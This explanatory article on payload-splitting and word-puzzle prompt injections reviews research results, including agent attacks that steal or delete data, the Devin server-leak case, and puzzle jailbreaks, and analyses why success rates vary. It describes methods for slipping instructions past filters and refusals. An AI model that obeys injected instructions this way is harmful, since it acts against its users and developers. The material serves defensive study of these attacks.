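# Payload splitting and word-puzzle prompt injection: how the attacks work and why their success rates vary

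## What are payload splitting and word-puzzle prompt injections?

Payload splitting and word-puzzle reframing are two ways to disguise a prompt injection. A prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a large language model treats as an instruction, against the wishes of the application's developer or user. The payload is the part of that text that states what the attacker wants done. In payload splitting, the attacker divides the payload into fragments that the model must join before it can act on them. In word-puzzle reframing, the attacker turns the payload, or its most revealing words, into a puzzle that the model must solve to recover the instruction. In both cases, the full instruction never appears in plain form, and the attack depends on the model to reconstruct it.

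### How outside text becomes an instruction

An application rarely sends the model only the user's words. An email assistant, for instance, builds one long text, the model's context, from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any outside material the request calls for, such as inbox messages or tool output. In *SoK*, a study of how attackers construct injections, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) write the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u the user's message and d the data. The model is supposed to follow s and u and treat d only as material to work on.

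In September 2022, Riley Goodside publicly asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to drop the translation and write a joke phrase, and GPT-3 wrote the phrase. Willison (2022) reported the experiment in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a post on his software blog. Testers still try to make models output a harmless phrase, which they call a marker phrase, as a sign that the injection worked.

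Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types part of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that it never runs the data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns developers not to expect an equivalent fix for prompt injection. A language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. The labels that mark a passage as "user" or "tool output" are more tokens in the same sequence. In his example, a candidate applies to a recruiter whose system scores CVs, and hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. That line works as a command, although the developer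 regarded the CV as data.

AI companies train their models to rank sources by authority. Damianakis and Psounis summarise several vendors' documents as a ranking with the provider's rules at the top, followed by the developer's prompt, then the user's message, and finally web pages, retrieved documents and tool outputs, which carry no authority. But models learn this ranking in training and can fail to apply it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built probes, which read a model's internal activity to estimate which role it assigns to a passage. They found that injected text falls in the same region of that activity as text from the trusted role it imitates, whatever its label. On their account, a command in a web page works because it sounds like a user. The degree of confusion, measured before the model produced any tokens, predicted the attack's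 success.

A prediction like that could have another cause, so I put more weight on an experiment Willison quotes from the same work.

In one dataset, average attack success fell from 61% to 10% when researchers reworded the injected text to keep its meaning but remove the style of the role it imitated.

### Who is attacking whom

An injection is direct when the person using the system types it, and indirect when someone places it in a document, web page or tool output that the system reads. In the notation above, the attacker's text enters u in the direct case and d in the indirect one. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by who the attacker is, which is the end user in direct injection and the owner or supplier of third-party content in indirect injection. In a direct injection, the user acts against the developer, whereas an indirect one usually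 harms a user who never sees the text.

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce content it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. Damianakis and Psounis distinguish jailbreaks by their goal and prompt injections by their method, which is to override the instructions of an application or a user. Some attacks are both. Forcing a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor is only an injection, because it breaks no safety rule. Coaxing forbidden content out of a model that has no system prompt to override is only a jailbreak.

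Writers have confused "prompt injection" with "jailbreaking" for years. Willison (2024) complained that people kept using the first term for the second, and Sander Schulhoff, founder of the prompt-writing education site Learn Prompting, wrote there that a discussion among Goodside, Willison and others had persuaded him that his own earlier usage was wrong. A success rate for one kind of attack is a poor guide to the other, because a jailbreak test measures whether a model will do something forbidden for its own user, while an injection test measures whether it will follow a stranger's instructions instead of its user's or developer's.

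### One marker phrase in three forms

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an assistant that summarises documents will obey a request inside one. The tester chooses "blue teapot" as the marker phrase and prepares three versions of the document.

| Form | What the document contains | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A request to write "blue teapot" | Follow the request |
| Split | The fragments "blue tea" and "pot", with a request to join them and write the result | Join the fragments, then follow the request |
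| Anagram | The word "blue" and the letters "optate", with a request to unscramble the letters and write both words | Solve the anagram, then follow the request |

An input filter is a rule or a model that checks text before the target model (the model the injection is meant to steer) acts on it. A filter that blocks the word "teapot" stops the plain version but passes the split and anagram versions. A filter that detects any request addressed to the assistant could catch all three, because the disguised versions hide what the attacker is asking for but still contain a visible request. The split version needs a reconstruction cue, which is text that tells the model to find the fragments and combine them, and the anagram needs a similar instruction to solve it.

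The fragments can be in different documents. Chhabra and colleagues describe a hiring assistant that reads résumés in which an applicant has scattered pieces of an instruction across different sections. Each piece looks harmless on its own, and the instruction appears only when the assistant joins or summarises the material.

*LLM Prompt Obfuscation*, an entry in the research organisation MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, covers injections that an attacker hides from people or automated guardrails, including text in encodings such as base64 and rot13. Word puzzles such as anagrams also fit this description. But a fixed rule turns base64 back into the original text, while the solver of an anagram has to search for a word that fits and may find the wrong one.

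### From malware to the HackAPrompt category

Payload splitting comes from conventional hacking, where attackers break a malicious program into pieces that don't trigger a defence individually. In February 2023, Kang, Li and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*. They had observed that models good at following instructions can do much of what a small program does, such as storing a string under a name, joining strings, carrying out steps in order and choosing between branches. A prompt can therefore supply a request in pieces and have the model join them.

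Kang and colleagues tested payload splitting on OpenAI's models in 25 scenarios, five each for hate speech, conspiracy theories, phishing, scams and fake product promotion. An attack succeeded if it triggered none of three defences: a filter on the prompt, a filter on the output, and the model's trained tendency to give a useless reply to a malicious request. Their percentages imply that 13 of the 25 requests passed without any disguise. Splitting got 11 of the other 12 through, which is the 92% they report.

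That figure should be read with caution. The experiment covered only twelve scenarios, and the researchers took up to nine attempts to write each prompt, so they could revise what failed. OpenAI later patched its defences against many of the specific prompts, although modified versions still worked. Most importantly, the experiment tested jailbreaks. The person typing the request wanted the result, and no outside document contained instructions that conflicted with the user's wishes. Even in that setting, splitting did not always work. In one fraud scenario, the input filter caught both a split prompt and an unsplit one with a misspelt keyword, but missed a prompt that combined the two tricks.

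Kang and colleagues also concluded that, if prompts resemble programs, a filter that does not run the model can stop only some attacks, because nobody can predict what a sufficiently complex program will do without running it. The comparison is suggestive but falls well short of proving that filters must miss split text, since a filter could easily join the strings too.

Other names were in use at the time. Learn Prompting treated "token smuggling" as roughly the same as obfuscation and included base64 among its examples. In *Payload Splitting*, Schulhoff uses "fragmentation concatenation" for breaking up a single forbidden word, into letters if necessary, so that the attacker keeps control of the exact word the model produces.

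*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) groups these names into one category, "payload splitting". It describes a competition in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts against three models, mostly trying to make them output a fixed phrase. Some challenges blocked a distinctive word in that phrase, which gave competitors a reason to split it. All the prompts were direct injections. To classify them, the organisers listed known techniques, removed near-duplicates from the list and kept "payload splitting" as the name for dividing an input into parts and having the model combine them.

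They classified it as task deflection, which means getting a model to do one task in the guise of another, and classified typos, encodings and translation as obfuscation. But Damianakis and Psounis classify fragmentation as obfuscation. Both choices are defensible because split payloads and anagrams both hide words and give the model a task. As a result, one dataset's count of "obfuscation attacks" may include split payloads that another dataset counts elsewhere.

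### Four steps to a successful attack

Every disguised injection has to complete four steps. It must pass the filter, if there is one. The model must assemble the payload correctly from the fragments or the puzzle. The model must then obey the assembled instruction, when it could also ignore it, refuse it or merely mention it in a summary. And the instruction must take effect, which an output filter, a missing permission or an attentive person can still prevent. The probability of overall success is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

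P(success) = P(pass) × P(assemble | pass) × P(obey | pass, assemble) × P(effect | pass, assemble, obey)

Suppose that very small fragments pass a filter most easily, but are also the ones the model most often fails to reassemble. The texts that pass the filter would then be the hardest to assemble. A tester who measured the assembly rate on all the texts, instead of only those that passed, and multiplied it by the pass rate would overstate the attack's success.

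The following table uses invented numbers to show how the formula behaves. A plain injection needs no assembly, so its second factor is 1.

| Attack | Pass | Assemble | Obey | Effect | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with filter | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5% |
| Split text, with filter | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5.4% |
| Plain text, no filter | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 15% |
| Split text, no filter | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 6% |

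With the filter in place, splitting succeeds 3.6 times as often as plain text. Without it, plain text succeeds 2.5 times as often as splitting, because there is no filter to evade and splitting has drawbacks. The model may fail to assemble the pieces, and here it is also less likely to obey the result. If the filter still passes 90% of split texts, splitting is the better choice for the attacker when the filter passes fewer than 36% of plain ones. The filter is still worth having because it lowers the success rate of the best available attack from 15% to 5.4%.

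The third factor is the hardest to guess. Schulhoff suggests that a model busy deciphering a complex input no longer applies its moderation, which would make it more likely to obey split text than plain text. Ye and colleagues' findings could mean the opposite, if a passage full of fragments and joining directions sounds less like an ordinary user. Schulhoff gives no measurement, and Ye and colleagues' result concerns style in general. The guess matters a lot, because using 0.5 instead of 0.2 for split text would make the two attacks tie at 15% when there is no filter.

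Published tests usually report only the final product, as an attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the attack meets the test's definition of success. That definition determines which steps count. In a marker-phrase test, the phrase only has to appear, so the fourth factor is close to 1. An agent (a model that can act through tools, such as sending email) may follow the injected instruction but have the action blocked. The success rate depends just as much on which trials are counted. In the HackAPrompt data, 7.7% of the prompts that competitors tried in the practice interface succeeded, compared with 83.2% of those they chose to submit for a score.

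## How does a model put a split instruction back together?

A language model predicts each token from all the tokens already in its context, so when it reaches a cue to reconstruct a split payload, it can use fragments that appeared thousands of words earlier. It has no special mechanism for this. An assistant uses the same ability to work out what a customer owes from a price on one page of a contract and a discount on another. A model without this ability would resist payload splitting but be useless for long documents.

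A model can put the pieces together in two ways. In the "blue teapot" example, it joins strings and must preserve every letter. An attacker can also divide an instruction's meaning between complete sentences. One sentence in a document might say that summaries of it end with the name of an object, and another, several pages later, that the object is a blue teapot. Joining those sentences end to end doesn't produce a command, but a reader who connects them knows what to write. This is harder for an input filter to catch than a split string, because connecting the sentences takes some understanding of both.

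### Where the fragments can sit

The position of the fragments determines what the model has to keep in its context until it reaches the cue. It also determines what is visible to a check that examines one message, document or tool output at a time.

| Position | What the model must retain | What a check of single items sees |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt or document | Only the text in front of it | Every fragment and the cue |
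| Successive turns of a conversation | The earlier turns, or a summary that preserves the fragments | One fragment, or the cue without the fragments |
| Separate documents | All the documents, in one context | One fragment in an otherwise ordinary document |
| Separate tool outputs | Earlier outputs, while it goes on working | One fragment, or the cue, in each output |

*PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing injections, includes an attack that splits an instruction across several annotations in one document, which look like routine references. When all the fragments are in the same document or prompt, the check receives all the text that the model does. If it misses the attack, it has failed to connect the fragments, and a better check of the same text could succeed.

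In a conversation, the application typically sends the earlier turns to the model again with each new message, so the model can combine fragments from different turns for as long as the application keeps them. When a conversation outgrows the context window, the application may drop the oldest turns or replace them with a summary. A summary could lose a fragment, or it could join two of them, as the attacker intended. A check that keeps no record of earlier messages examines only one fragment at a time.

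Fragments in separate documents only work if the application combines them, which is why Chhabra and colleagues locate the weakness in the step where a system aggregates what it has retrieved. The attacker can't always count on the system retrieving every fragment. If a search tool returns each of two planted documents half the time, independently, it returns both only a quarter of the time.

An agent reads tool outputs one at a time and acts between them, so an attacker can split a plan across several outputs while keeping each instruction whole. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), a classification of indirect injections, describes a documented attack of this kind on the coding agent Devin. While Devin was investigating a software issue, instructions on one web page led it to start a local server that exposed its files and then visit a second page. Instructions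 on that page led it to open the server to the public internet and leak the address. Devin didn't have to reassemble an instruction, because each page contained a complete one and the server from the first step was still running for the second. A filter that checked either page alone would have found a readable command, but would have had to assess the danger of that step without seeing the other.

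Chang and colleagues call an attack "multi-payload" when it needs complementary instructions or data from several inputs that the attacker controls. They warn that defences which inspect each input independently may miss such attacks, and that detection may require linking information across sources and over time. They distinguish these attacks from "mosaic prompts", in which a malicious user collects harmless-looking answers from a model and combines them outside the model.

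Most of the nine benchmarks that Chang and colleagues classified concentrated on single payloads, and multi-payload attacks came mainly from StepJack, a benchmark built to study them. A program can encode the payloads of an existing benchmark without changing anything else, but spreading an attack over several inputs usually means changing the benchmark or the agent's environment. Until someone does that, a low success rate on a standard benchmark is weak evidence of how well split attacks work. Results can carry over poorly even without splitting. GPT-5.6-Luna, a low-priced OpenAI model, resisted all 40 cases that the researchers sampled from one benchmark, but 7 of 40 variants succeeded after they made the injections conditional, kept them on the user's topic and had them alter content instead of adding actions.

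### Fragments spread over log entries

Logs suit this attack because an outsider can add many entries without breaking into anything. *LogJack* (2026), a benchmark for agents that debug cloud software, assumes an attacker with no special access, since error messages typically include the input that caused the error. Security logs are even more exposed. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) argues that they exist to record what attackers do, so hostile text is part of the evidence the model has to analyse.

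*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that summarise logs, sort alerts and investigate threats for security staff. Its benchmark contains 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 (a fifth) are adversarial. The attacks aimed to conceal activity, raise false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output. Under baseline conditions, attacks on three production models succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and up to 88.2%.

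The researchers then divided payloads among several log entries, a method they call Context Stitching, to evade filters that examine each entry alone. It succeeded 76.4% of the time, seven percentage points below the baseline average. If a filter let every split payload through but stopped more than about one in twelve of the complete ones, splitting would be the better choice for the attacker.

At baseline, the models followed more than four-fifths of the injected instructions they received, so the result mainly confirms that they can find and combine pieces from different entries. It can't show whether splitting would help against a model that usually refuses.

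Karanjai and colleagues also tested layered defences, which combined an input filter, a hardened system prompt and a check on the output. They report a 90.4% reduction in attacks, with 8.4% still succeeding. This implies a starting rate of about 88%, close to the highest baseline result. The same reduction applied to Context Stitching would have left about 7.3% succeeding. The defence result therefore probably describes the baseline attacks and is not a reliable measure of protection against split ones.

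### An experiment with two fragments and a cue

*Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would carry out an instruction that they had to reconstruct. The agents ran on three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6-Luna) and four smaller models (Qwen-3.6-27B, Ministral-3-14B, Gemma-4-31B and Muse-Glimmer-30B), and worked with email, GitHub and Slack.

Each environment had three ordinary user tasks. For each task, the researchers set nine attack objectives, three each for stealing data, damaging a reputation and deleting data. That makes 27 task-objective pairs per environment and 81 per model. The attacker could write emails, repository content or chat messages that the agent might retrieve, but couldn't change the user's request or the system prompt.

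The payload consisted of two fragments and a reconstruction cue, placed in long filler text. The rules didn't allow the cue to name the action, target, tool or data. In the main experiment, all three parts arrived in the same retrieved content.

Lee and colleagues then used an automated search to adapt the attack. A language model rewrote the fragments and the cue based on reports of what the agent had done, with at most 129 runs of the agent for each pair. To do the same, an attacker would need a copy of the agent to practise on and be able to see its tool calls.

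For comparison, they ran a fixed version of the fragmented attack, based on work by Fu and colleagues, and several attacks that gave the whole instruction. The closest match, modelled on the earlier Trojan Hippo attack, used the same search but no filler. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The adapted fragments were tested with 8,000 tokens of filler. The fourth column shows the highest rate for each model among four automated attacks that used whole instructions.

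| Model | Fixed fragments | Complete instruction, same search | Best complete-instruction attack | Adapted fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.5 | 56.8 | 66.7 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.7 | 46.9 | 46.9 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 8.6 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 17.3 | 71.6 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 3.7 | 54.3 | 84.0 | 61.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.6 | 37.0 | 38.3 | 91.4 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 7.4 | 23.5 | 32.1 | 72.8 |
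| Average | 5.1 | 32.8 | 41.1 | 61.4 |

Fixed fragments rarely worked, so splitting an instruction and burying it in a long text is a weak attack by itself. Adaptation raised the average success rate from 5.1% to 61.4%. Some of that increase may come from having more attempts, because a pair appears to count as a success once any run in the search succeeds. An attack with a 1% chance per run would succeed at least once in 129 independent runs about 73% of the time. The 61.4% therefore measures how often a persistent attacker with a practice copy finds something that works, not the chance that one planted email succeeds.

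Extra attempts can't explain why split instructions did better than complete ones, because both had the same search budget. Filter evasion can't explain it either, since Lee and colleagues describe no filter in front of the agents. In terms of the four steps, a complete instruction had nothing to pass or assemble, yet it still did worse on average. Some agents must have obeyed a reconstructed instruction that they would have ignored or refused if it had been stated outright. Fu and colleagues had reported a similar pattern for harmful requests scattered through long texts.

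The size of the advantage depended heavily on the model. Adapted fragments succeeded in 8.6% of pairs on GPT-5.6-Luna, all of them in email, and in 91.4% on Gemma-4-31B. On GPT-4.1, they succeeded in only one more pair out of 81 than the complete instruction did under the same search. They did worse than another automated attack, TAP, on GPT-4.1 and, by 22 points, on Ministral-3-14B. Both models were already easy to attack with complete instructions. Splitting helped most on models such as Qwen-3.6-27B that resisted complete instructions fairly well, which suggests that their protection depended on the instruction appearing in one piece.

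The gain from splitting also varied by environment. It was about 38 points in email and 39 in Slack, but only 8.5 on GitHub, where complete instructions already succeeded in half the pairs. When the goal was to steal data on GitHub, complete instructions succeeded more often than split ones (66.7% against 55.6%). Across all environments, agents under the split attack still completed the user's task in 49.4% of pairs, so a user would often have received the expected result and had no obvious reason to look further.

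When the researchers repeated the whole search three times on four of the models, the success rates for adapted fragments had standard deviations of only 0.7 to 3.8 points. The result is stable for these 81 pairs, but the repeats can't show how well it extends to other tasks. The choice of models is also narrow, with none of Anthropic's Claude models and none of the leading companies' current flagships.

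### Why does filler text matter?

Adapted fragments differed from the complete instruction both in being split and in coming with 8,000 tokens of filler (roughly 6,000 English words). To separate the two effects, Lee and colleagues tested split and complete instructions, each with and without filler, and ran an independent search with the same budget for each of the four combinations.

| Attack | No filler | 8,000 tokens of filler |
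|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Two fragments and a cue | 0% | 75.3% |

This test covered only GPT-5.1, Qwen-3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, the four models on which splitting had gained the most, so the 75.3% is higher than the 61.4% for all seven. On the other three models, adapted fragments had led complete instructions by only about five points on average, and it is unknown whether filler matters as much for them.

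Without filler, the fragments failed in all 324 pairs across four models. With 2,000 tokens of filler, adapted fragments succeeded in about 70% of pairs on the same models. Across all seven models, the success rate was 54.1% with 2,000 tokens, 56.4% with 4,000, 61.4% with 8,000 and 60.8% with 16,000. An attacker therefore doesn't need a very long document, and more text doesn't always help. In Slack, success rose with every increase in length, but GPT-5.1's overall rate fell from 65.4% to 49.4% between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens.

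Lee and colleagues report the effect of filler but don't explain it. No attack succeeded without filler, more likely because the agents understood the combined instruction and did not obey it than because they had trouble joining the pieces. Two labelled fragments should be easier to combine when they are next to each other than when they are pages apart. Kang and colleagues' split prompts had worked without filler, but those were jailbreaks.

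Adding filler lowered the success rate of complete instructions by four points on average, which suggests that long text doesn't make agents less careful in general. A more promising explanation is that fragments beside their cue look more obviously like a trick than a plain request does, and that distance hides the trick until the agent has started collecting the pieces. Schulhoff's suggestion that a model stops moderating its input while deciphering it would also fit. Varying the distance between the fragments while keeping the amount of filler constant could help test these explanations. Lee and colleagues placed the fragments at random and report their results by length, so their results don't settle the question.

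The search itself could also partly explain the zero result. The language model that wrote the attacks had instructions that described a payload with a very long body. If the researchers kept those instructions for the version without filler, the model was writing fragments to fit a long text that wasn't there. An exact zero on four different models is surprising enough to justify repeating the test with a search designed for short texts.

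If the effect is real, tests on short documents can miss a vulnerability. A tester who puts two fragments and a cue into a one-page document may see no successes and conclude that the model is immune, when the same attack would succeed with a few more pages of harmless text.

### What happens when a fragment is missing?

If the instruction were hidden in the cue, the fragments would be irrelevant. To check for this, Lee and colleagues took adapted attacks that had succeeded on the same four models, replaced one or both fragments with neutral text of equal length, and ran each version three times. They didn't use the search to adjust the attacks after the replacement. When both fragments were replaced, the cue never produced the attack.

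With one fragment left, the success rate ranged from 0% to 29.3% across models and environments. The rules forbade either fragment to contain the whole instruction, but some evidently contained more of it than intended, and an agent could sometimes guess the rest. The highest rates came mainly from Gemma-4-31B when it received only the fragment labelled second. In such cases the attack was close to an ordinary injection surrounded by padding, and a filter that examined the fragment alone would have had something to detect.

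Usually, though, the agents needed both pieces. In 17 of the 24 combinations of model, environment and remaining fragment, the rate was below 10%, although all of these attacks had succeeded in full form.

### Can an agent join fragments from separate tool outputs?

Lee and colleagues also put the two fragments in separate tool outputs and divided the filler between them. To help the attack, they repeated each fragment three times within its output and added a short opening text that encouraged the agent to retain related information. The final output contained the cue, and the search adapted all these parts together. The attack succeeded in 40.7% of pairs with 8,000 tokens of filler and in 47.6% with 16,000.

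With 8,000 tokens, the attack success rate fell from 71.6% to 3.7% on Qwen-3.6-27B and from 91.4% to 37.0% on Gemma-4-31B, compared with when both fragments arrived together. It rose from 58.0% to 70.4% on GPT-4.1 and from 61.7% to 85.2% on Ministral-3-14B, and both higher rates were slightly above that of the best complete-instruction attack on the same model. GPT-5.6-Luna resisted every attack.

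The repetition and the opening text make these changes hard to interpret. Qwen-3.6-27B may have lost track of the earlier fragment, or the repeated text may have made the injection easier to recognise. On GPT-4.1 and Ministral-3-14B, the added text may have helped the attack more than separating the fragments hindered it. The experiment does show that several agents can carry part of an instruction from one tool output to another and act on it when the rest arrives.

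A check that looked for a complete harmful instruction in each output would probably have let most of them through. A check for any text meant to direct the agent would have had more to detect, because the opening text and the cue still addressed the agent directly and the repetition was conspicuous. Lee and colleagues didn't test such a check, and they name stronger defences as a next step.

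## What changes when an instruction is written as a word puzzle?

Joining the pieces of a split string restores the payload, because the pieces still contain all its letters in order. A word puzzle instead removes the words that would reveal the instruction and leaves only clues to them. In the "blue teapot" example, the letters of "optate" have 360 possible arrangements. If the model finds the right one, the complete instruction exists only in the text it writes before answering or in the internal activity that produces the answer.

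### How hard should the puzzle be?

The attacker needs a puzzle that the target model solves but the filter doesn't. Suppose the filter blocks every puzzle it solves and passes the rest, and that whether the filter solves a puzzle is independent of whether the model does. The numbers below are invented.

| Puzzle | Filter solves it | Target solves it | Passes the filter and is solved |
|---|---|---|---|
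| Easy | 80% | 95% | 19% |
| Moderate | 30% | 80% | 56% |
| Hard | 2% | 20% | 20% |

If the filter and the target each solved a puzzle independently with the same probability p, the last column would be p(1 − p), which never exceeds 25%. The real figure would probably be lower, because similar models tend to fail on the same puzzles. But if the filter doesn't attempt to solve puzzles, the attacker can choose an easy one that the target nearly always gets right.

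Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *The TIP of the Iceberg*, measured how much such filters miss when faced with "Task-in-Prompt" attacks. These attacks replace a telling word in the request with a task that produces it, such as decoding a cipher, answering a riddle or tracing code. Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, detected 98% of plain harmful requests, 61% when the telling word was in base64, 35% when it was spelled in the phonetic alphabet and 7% when Python code produced it. A keyword filter fell from 100% to 0%, but both figures follow from the design, because its list consisted of the words that the researchers had replaced.

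### How well do word searches, anagrams and crosswords work?

In *PUZZLED*, Ahn and Lee (2026) tested three familiar kinds of puzzle on AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful instructions that models are supposed to refuse. Their software removed three to six words from each instruction, taking more from longer ones. It removed harmful words first, then words that gave away the topic.

The word search hid the missing words in a grid of letters. The anagram joined them into one string and scrambled it, which is harder to solve than several short anagrams. The crossword used symbols, without a grid, in place of letters that the words shared, so solving one word helped with the others. Clues could give a word's length and part of speech and describe it indirectly. The model had to find the words, restore the sentence and respond to it.

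GPT-4o rated each response for harm on a scale from 1 to 10, and scores of 7 or higher counted as successes. The attack success rate was 96.5% on GPT-4.1, 94.4% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 92.3% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 86.7% on GPT-4o and 74.2% on the small Llama 3.1 8B. The average of these rates, 88.8%, is the paper's headline figure.

That average uses whichever puzzle worked best on each model, which an attacker would have to find by trying all three. Each type of puzzle still averaged above 75% by itself, so success didn't depend much on that choice. GPT-4o graded all the responses, including its own. The five models were recent in mid-2025, and none is a current flagship.

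In another test on 100 instructions, Ahn and Lee varied the number of missing words from one to six. With more missing words, success rose on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but dropped sharply on Llama 3.1 8B, most of all with crosswords. Hiding more words leaves less text that could trigger a refusal, but it also makes the puzzle harder, and the harder puzzles seem to have been too difficult for the small Llama model.

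The puzzles removed the usual words for a topic but left much of its meaning in the clues. The published clue for "phishing", for instance, describes it as digital fraud aimed at stealing sensitive information. A model that could interpret this clue could infer roughly what the request was about before solving the puzzle.

### Does safety training depend on familiar wording?

One explanation is that safety training covers familiar wording better than disguised wording. Berezin and colleagues take from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) the idea that models learn to recognise certain words and kinds of request during this training. General training covers far more forms of text, so a model can learn to read a riddle without learning to refuse the request hidden in it.

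In *WordGame*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) traced the problem to the data used for preference training. The developer shows the model a harmful request with two responses, usually a refusal and a harmful answer, and adjusts the model to make the refusal more likely relative to the harmful answer. The effect should be strongest for requests that resemble the training examples, and weaker when neither response fits the prompt. When a prompt asks the model to explain some clues first, an immediate refusal and an immediate harmful answer both skip that step.

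To test this, Zhang and colleagues built up their attack in stages on a tenth of AdvBench. They replaced the most harmful word with a guessing game, then required the model to discuss the clues, and finally added unrelated general-knowledge questions for it to answer beforehand. The table gives success rates in per cent, with several attempts allowed for each request.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | GPT-4 | Claude 3 |
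|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guessing game | 98 | 62 | 68 | 38 |
| Game and discussion of clues | 100 | 74 | 80 | 46 |
| Game, discussion and unrelated questions | 96 | 86 | 78 | 76 |

Replacing one word accounted for most of the difference on three of the models. On Claude 3, the unrelated questions added 30 points although they hid nothing, which supports the idea that an unfamiliar form of response matters too. These models are old, and the rates would be lower with a single attempt.

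The best evidence for the wording explanation comes from attacks that contain no puzzle. Berezin and colleagues compared their method with others on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests. Against GPT-4o, Python puzzles succeeded on 86% of the requests, putting the request in the past tense succeeded on 82%, and plain requests succeeded on 3%. Changing the tense works nearly as well as a puzzle, so solving one can't be essential.

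Translation gave a similar result in *Making Them Ask and Answer* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Their method, disguise and reconstruction, hides the letters of a request inside other words, adds fragments of the original words as hints, and has the model write out the restored request at the start of its response. It succeeded on 93.3% of requests to GPT-3.5. When the researchers replaced only the disguise with a Swahili translation, the rate was still 80.8%. On Llama 2, however, the same change lowered the rate from 69.2% to 11.7%, mostly because the model misunderstood the Swahili.

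Unfamiliar wording doesn't always help an attack succeed. Llama 2 refused 85.5% of the requests that Liu and colleagues wrote in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet. Either the model decoded enough of the text to refuse it, or the cipher itself triggered the refusal.

### Does solving a puzzle distract the model?

Schulhoff suggests that a model stops moderating its input while it deciphers it. Liu and colleagues offer a similar but more technical explanation based on the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. They report that their word puzzles take up about 10% of the attention, and argue that this leaves less for the system prompt and the harmful parts of the request. They compare this to information overload in people.

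The comparison is weak because attention weights add up to one, so any extra text receives a share of them. A recipe of the same length might also receive 10%. To show that puzzles distract a model, an experiment would have to compare them with ordinary text that received the same share.

*DrAttack* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also explains the attack's success by attention. Its method splits a request into grammatical phrases and gives the model a harmless worked example of how to combine such phrases. Human evaluators judged it successful on about 80% of requests to GPT-4. In two open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, splitting a request lowered the probability of the words that typically open a refusal. This is evidence that splitting makes refusal less likely, but the wording explanation predicts the same result.

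A better-supported idea, from Liu and colleagues, is that models have weaker safeguards against harmful text in their own responses. Harmful instructions in safety training usually appear in the user's message. If a model writes out the solution to a puzzle, the restored instruction appears in its response, where training included few examples of refusing it.

The researchers tested the effect of position by adding the opening lines of a harmful answer to their attack, either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's response. On Llama 2, the attack succeeded 9.2% of the time with the lines in the message and 75.8% with them in the response. On Mixtral, the rates were 64.1% and 93.3%. Position clearly matters, but the original attack, without the added lines, had already succeeded 69.2% of the time on Llama 2. Most of the gap on that model therefore came from the drop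 when harmful text became visible in the message. The wording explanation would also predict that drop.

The model also doesn't have to write the solution down. In one example from Berezin and colleagues, the prompt tells the model to remember the decoded word and use it without saying it. They describe this unspoken decoding as a core feature of their attacks, and the attacks still worked.

Puzzle attacks owe some of their success to other instructions in the prompt. The prompts of Liu and colleagues also dictated a cooperative opening for the response and discouraged warnings. Removing these instructions cut the success rate on the Mistral model from 94.1% to 17.5%, while removing only the puzzle disguise cut it to 81.7%. On Llama 2, the attack needed both, as the rate fell to 5.8% without the instructions and to zero without the disguise.

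### Can a task make a model comply even when nothing is hidden?

A third explanation is that presenting the instruction as a task makes compliance look like part of solving a puzzle. The Task-in-Prompt experiments allow an unusually direct check of this because some of their prompts included the answer.

Berezin and colleagues combined ten ways of encoding a word with four harmful requests and three levels of help, for 120 prompts. At the hardest level, the prompt didn't explain the encoding. The middle level explained it, and the easiest also stated the hidden word. All six models the researchers tested had refused each plain request in all 100 runs. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the six, judged whether a response contained the forbidden material. A manual check of 100 judgements found 92% of them correct, so small differences between success rates mean little.

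The table shows the success rates in per cent, averaged over the ten encodings, for one of the four requests, which was about counterfeit money. These prompts asked for the answer directly, without attributing it to a fictional speaker.

| Model | No explanation | Encoding explained | Hidden word stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.3 | 37.3 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.0 | 12.8 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.6 | 45.7 | 51.4 |
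| Phi 3.5 Mini | 2.2 | 22.4 | 74.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | 43.4 | 44.4 | 88.3 |

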